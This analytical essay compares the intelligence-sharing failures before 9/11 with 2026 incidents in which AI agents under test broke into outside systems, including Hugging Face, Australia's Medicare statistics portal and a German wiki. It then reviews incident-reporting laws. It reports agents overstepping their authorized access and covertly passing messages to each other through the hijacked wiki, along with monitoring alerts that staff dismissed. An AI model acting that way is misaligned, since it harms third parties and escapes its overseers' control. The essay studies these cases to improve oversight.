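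Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a technology conference in June 2025 that AI had sped up the release of the government's files on the assassination of President Kennedy. Programs scanned the files for anything that should stay secret, which people had previously done page by page. Much of this help in deciding what may be released could also apply to sharing between agencies. But the files released that March included the Social Security numbers of living people. It is unclear whether a program or a person had checked those pages, and an official would want to know before trusting automatic redaction to protect a spy's name.

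All three uses left decisions with the people who already made them. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) argues that agencies are interested enough in new tools, and that the main barriers are rigid hierarchies, separate offices and excessive caution about risk. AI may amplify existing inefficiencies unless agencies change how they operate. The paper covers government in general, but the House Intelligence Committee's review found that useful fragments still stay inside the agency that collected them. A search tool can find those fragments only if the agency gives it access.

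### Integration as one more service

Drexler could object that this account leaves too much to people. In his 2019 report, he pointed out that broad abilities usually come from coordinating narrow ones, as in a company whose chemists, accountants and engineers each know different things. Machines can learn this kind of coordination too. He described a translation system in which one component passed fragments of each sentence to a few specialized components, chosen from thousands. The specialties emerged during training. If a program can learn to coordinate these components, it might also learn to route reports among agencies.

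ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects AI agents across society to hold each person's private information and negotiate on that person's behalf, which would make it much easier to find partners, reach agreements and enforce them. An intelligence agency could use a similar agent to discuss a case with other agencies' agents, revealing only what its own rules allowed.

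The objection is largely right about the technical work. A service could match names, compare scenarios and suggest who should see a report, and it might well do this better than a committee. But the government has already created an integrator, the NCTC, and Congress did not let it direct operations. An AI service with the same charter could not direct them either, and an FBI office could still label its recommendations "Routine".

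Congress could give an integrating system more authority than it gave the NCTC, but a system that reads every agency's files indefinitely, decides for itself what to look for and orders a response is no longer a bounded service. Drexler would avoid this by dividing the work, so that one system proposes, another criticizes and a person approves. The response then depends on that person having the authority to act and paying attention, and that person works within an institution, as Tenet and the acting director of the FBI did in August 2001.

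### Agents, tools and handoffs

Another objection is that people will not stay with bounded services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete systems that only give advice, because waiting for a person to read the advice and act on it takes time and money. He also thought agents would become more intelligent, because they can learn faster by choosing which data to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

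The failure in 2000 was in choosing what to look at. A search service would have returned Hazmi's surname and stopped. An agent with the open task of finding out about the three men might have gone on to check the visa files, the arrival records and the San Diego telephone directory. This is a strong reason to prefer agents for the first step. But such an agent would need access to several agencies' files and the freedom to follow any lead. The risks of leaks and of spying on innocent people would grow with every file it could open.

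Drexler expects people to hand control to AI systems where a slower rival would lose, as in missile defense and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions differ because they matter more and usually allow more time. If AI systems can make excellent decisions, they can also offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose quickly from a short list. Leaders can also approve a response in advance, as the United States has done in its plans for nuclear war. Keep The Future Human, an online essay, likewise argues that AI used as a tool can provide almost everything people want without uncontrollable general systems. However, a summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored.

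Government agencies feel this pressure more from enemies than from competitors, and the summer of 2001 gives some idea of how much time handoffs between people can take. "Mary", rereading the Kuala Lumpur cables in her free time, took 28 days to find the one about Hazmi's flight, which left 21 days before the attacks. An AI service could have cut the reading to minutes and given the FBI seven weeks instead of three. But if an office allows 30 days for a routine lead, as the FBI did, faster reading only moves the wait to a later stage.

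Some handoffs don't need a person to approve them when they happen. A border inspector who finds a name on the watchlist can stop the traveler without asking anyone in Washington, because officials have already decided what a listed name means. Agencies could treat more cases this way, as with the default rule for suspects who hold US visas. Deciding in advance works for events that somebody has foreseen and actions that an official can undo. An arrest or a strike on the wrong person is much harder to undo, and officials will have no rule for a new kind of attack.

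### If one actor pulls ahead

Drexler's defense also assumes that the defenders have roughly the same technology as anyone who might attack. This assumption could fail if one country secretly made a large advance in AI hardware. Its services would then outperform everybody else's, and other countries could not threaten to stop that country even if they had copies of the same software. A country might also strike early if its services predicted that the first to act would win.

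His *Framework* replies that nobody can be confident of winning such a race. Governments do not know what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out, so betting everything on dominance would be reckless. AI could also make everyone so much richer that a larger share would hardly be worth fighting over. He proposes agreements that would let each side verify that the others were not preparing to attack, without seeing all their secrets.

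This gives careful leaders good reasons to cooperate, but it is less reassuring about a leader who is overconfident or trusts a service that predicts victory. Other countries would also have to notice that a rival was pulling ahead. The signs might include chip purchases, power use, vanished research papers and departing engineers. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and private companies might each see one of these signs. Commercial secrecy would make it harder to put them together, since a company has even less reason than the CIA to share what it knows.

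## How warnings about AI incidents moved in 2026

During internal tests at AI companies in 2026, some agents got into other organizations' computer systems without anyone's authorization. The damage seems to have been small, and Australia's prime minister called the breach of an Australian government website minor. But one organization often had information that another needed, and enough of the dates are public to trace how it moved between them.

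| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dormant German wiki (OpenAI's agents) | Spring, for two months | Weeks before September 5 | The public, by September 5; the European Commission, on a date it will not give |
| Three organizations (Anthropic's models) | From April | By July 30 | The public, July 30 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (an OpenAI agent) | June 18 | By August 12 | Services Australia, September 10; the public, late September |
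| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | July 11 to 13 | July 20, after earlier signs in late May and on June 27 | Law enforcement and the public, by July 16, without the culprit's name; the public, July 21, with it |
| Outside systems (Meta's models) | During testing | By late August | The public, by late August |

### Hugging Face: nine days to make a match

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion on the weekend of July 11, ended it two days later, and published an account on July 16. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was.

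*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask about the attack, and neither company realized that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. On July 19 OpenAI found that its agents had been attacking its own systems. Its investigators found some Hugging Face credentials and on July 20 asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

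Credentials, like passport numbers, seldom produce false matches. The companies could have found the match on July 16 by comparing details, although OpenAI may not have had the credentials by then. They found it by luck four days later, while OpenAI was asking for something else.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the attack to OpenAI's public statement on July 21. OpenAI says it took nine of those days to recognize that its agents were responsible and one to announce it, so the delay was mostly a failure to recognize its role.

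OpenAI had a better chance to act before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That claim is weaker and easier to defend than the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Two groups at the company had seen related trouble a month apart, and neither stopped the tests. OpenAI failed to take ownership of the warnings as well as to recognize their significance, much as the FBI did when the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case reached the same unit.

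Outsiders have only partly checked this account. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study how the agents behaved. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. The CIA's inspector general also worked within a narrow scope after September 11, but he could ask what the agency's own staff had known and done. State attorneys general may learn more. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama has sent a subpoena.

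### Medicare: 84 days, then nine

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It read files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI discovered the access only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old training and test runs.

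In November, Australia's government released nearly 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used to reconstruct who knew what. OpenAI had a written record of the breach by August 12 but did not e-mail Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10. For the first 55 of the 84 days before that e-mail, nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach, because nobody had looked. For the other 29, the company knew and did not tell the agency, so only those days were a failure to share information.

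The e-mail went to a public inbox for security tips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff looked at the inbox, which attracted hoaxes, once a day. They found the message after almost 36 hours, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking it on Monday. On Tuesday, September 15, they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard on September 17 and the prime minister's office on September 19.

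Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute that year, but it also heard nothing until September 19. That afternoon, someone from the minister's office texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to ask whether he had involved the institute, partly because people would ask when it had been told. He replied that he had not, because the first effort had gone into verifying and containing a cyber incident. That order made sense for a security team, but it meant that for nine days the government treated the case as a website vulnerability, and the people whose job was to ask why an AI agent had exploited it did not know about it.

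On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned Australian organizations about the Hugging Face attack and the risks of increasingly capable agents. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier. Nobody in Canberra could have known that in July, but the warning could have led agencies to decide what they would do if an AI company wrote to them. A simple rule that any message from an AI developer goes to a person the same day would have saved most of the first 36 hours, though it would not have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay.

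Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The news might have come up at that meeting. OpenAI's security staff had known for weeks, but Altman may not have known.

Restrictions on sharing warnings played a smaller part. On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six incidents, but left out the Medicare breach. The framework puts incidents that affect another organization on a "Slow Track", so other possible victims hear last about the incidents that matter most to them. OpenAI's reason is security, and announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help others exploit it. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity also told the minister's office that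 he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

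### Could anyone see all the cases?

Nobody could connect the incidents until the companies announced them. OpenAI knew only about its own agents, and it found one case after another. Anthropic said on July 30 that its Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic may have been slow to notice the breaches or slow to disclose them, and the dates alone do not show which. The same is true of Meta. METR and Redwood had the best access of any outsiders, but the period they could study began eight days after the Medicare breach and a month after the first signs in May.

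The wiki is a clearer case of failing to tell others. OpenAI's agents had used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers found the activity, and that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it. OpenAI's explanation, which PYMNTS repeats from Reuters, is that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior. That is partly fair, because there was no custom for telling people that an agent had misbehaved, as there was for reporting software flaws. OpenAI followed the custom for flaws when its agents found one in another company's software, and reported it to the vendor.

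Even a perfect system for sharing reports would have contained very little before July 11, because the companies had apparently not yet noticed most of these incidents. It might have contained OpenAI's observation from May and its alert from June. Someone whose job was to ask whether the agents might reach another company could have read both and insisted on stopping the tests, though someone at OpenAI could have done so more easily.

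Publicity did more than any formal channel to bring the cases together. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day Hugging Face published its account. The attack then led OpenAI to search its old runs, where it found the Medicare breach. Anthropic and Meta announced their own incidents soon afterward, perhaps for the same reason. The British evidence against Moussaoui surfaced in much the same way after September 11.

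On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on the lessons of September 11. *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026), from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, quotes his warning that AI lets "a small cell or a hostile government move at machine speed". Legislators were mostly picturing people using AI to attack, which is a reasonable fear and a natural one at a hearing about terrorism. In that summer's cases, however, nobody had given the agents a target outside their tests.

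### Where the comparison with 2001 fails

The CIA and the FBI both answered to the president, and a 1998 directive told the CIA to send terrorists' names to the agencies that needed them. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Services Australia had no common superior and, as far as anyone has shown, no rule requiring one to warn another within a set time. The 9/11 Commission's finding that nobody was in charge described a defect in one government, whereas nobody was in charge in 2026 because no one had ever created a position overseeing all these organizations.

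The company with the information was also the one at fault. A CIA officer who sent the FBI Mihdhar's visa details would not have been confessing to anything, whereas a company that reports its own agent may be inviting lawsuits and subpoenas. Compared with the officer in the earlier calculation about whether to share a report, the company risks much more by sharing, and almost all the benefit goes to others. This makes the 29 days easier to understand but does not excuse them.

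Other differences made the job easier than in 2001. The agents' actions were in the companies' own records, and OpenAI could go back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", whereas no FBI analyst could replay what Mihdhar had done in San Diego. Hugging Face was also free to publish what it knew without anyone's consent or a security clearance. An incident report describes something that has already happened, so it is less ambiguous than a rumor of a future attack. The 2026 record is therefore evidence of how slowly fairly clear news can travel between organizations, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have pieced together a hidden plan.

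### Who has to report

The best-known American law on reporting AI incidents is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define the term the same way, although New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to WXXI News.

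Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". They thought the Hugging Face attack arguably met parts of this definition but probably not the part about catastrophe. California reached the same result, and an official of its Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

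Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only if an incident shows a greater risk, when officials usually need the report to tell whether it does. The intelligence agencies' "need to know" rule had the same flaw. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services replied, in effect, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A much lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports that someone would have to read. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports and reserving fast notice for the worst.

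California can share the reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public cannot request them, according to the law's text on CounselStack. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what a state may share about companies' internal use of AI, which they expect to be the source of the most important warnings.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. Since August the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever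 is higher. Because every such company reports to one office, its staff could in principle see incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together. The act also allows the EU to share reports with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

But the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says that an internal research model did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did file a report about the wiki. A Commission spokesperson would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay.

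Australia is writing its own rules because of the Medicare case. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a new AI safety regulator and a duty to report incidents within a fixed period, whose length the government has not yet set. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to stay silent. The legislation is due in 2027. Although the prime minister had already discussed the breach in public, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

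OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the summer's incidents triggered that law.

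### Washington's answer

The American federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. On September 29 the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal and external reviews of their work. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Congress has passed no broad law on AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on September 25. Such a channel could carry an urgent warning between the two governments, but each can pass on only what its own companies have disclosed.

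On October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the force's charter includes reviewing how the government now receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The force has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027.

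| Arrangement | Can it compel reports? | Does it pool them? | Can it assign action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois | Yes, for a narrow class of incidents | Each state collects its own; California may pass them on | Not beyond the state |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once a model is on the market | Yes, at the AI Office | Partly: the Commission can demand corrective measures from a company and fine it |
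| Australia's planned law | Yes, once it passes | Probably, at the new regulator | Partly, through penalties on companies |
| White House accord | No | No arrangement announced | No |
| US-China channel | No | Only what the two governments choose to share | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No power announced | Not yet | It coordinates agencies, which keep their own powers |

The Force most resembles the NCTC, but it was set up by a presidential announcement and a charter rather than an act of Congress. It also answers to a director whose own office has just lost many of its staff. Direct access to the president could make up for some of these disadvantages, as pressure from the top did during the millennium alert.

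The Force's purpose may be a bigger problem than its powers. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports its tasks in a single sentence, which puts ensuring that the United States continues to lead the world in the technology first and protecting Americans second. Congress once gave the FAA a similar pair of duties, to promote aviation and to regulate it. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and has argued against a pause in development. He might still want prompt reports of every incident, since the country could lose its lead through a security failure. But under its charter the Force is to recommend improvements under existing authorities, and a general duty on companies to report would almost certainly need a new law.
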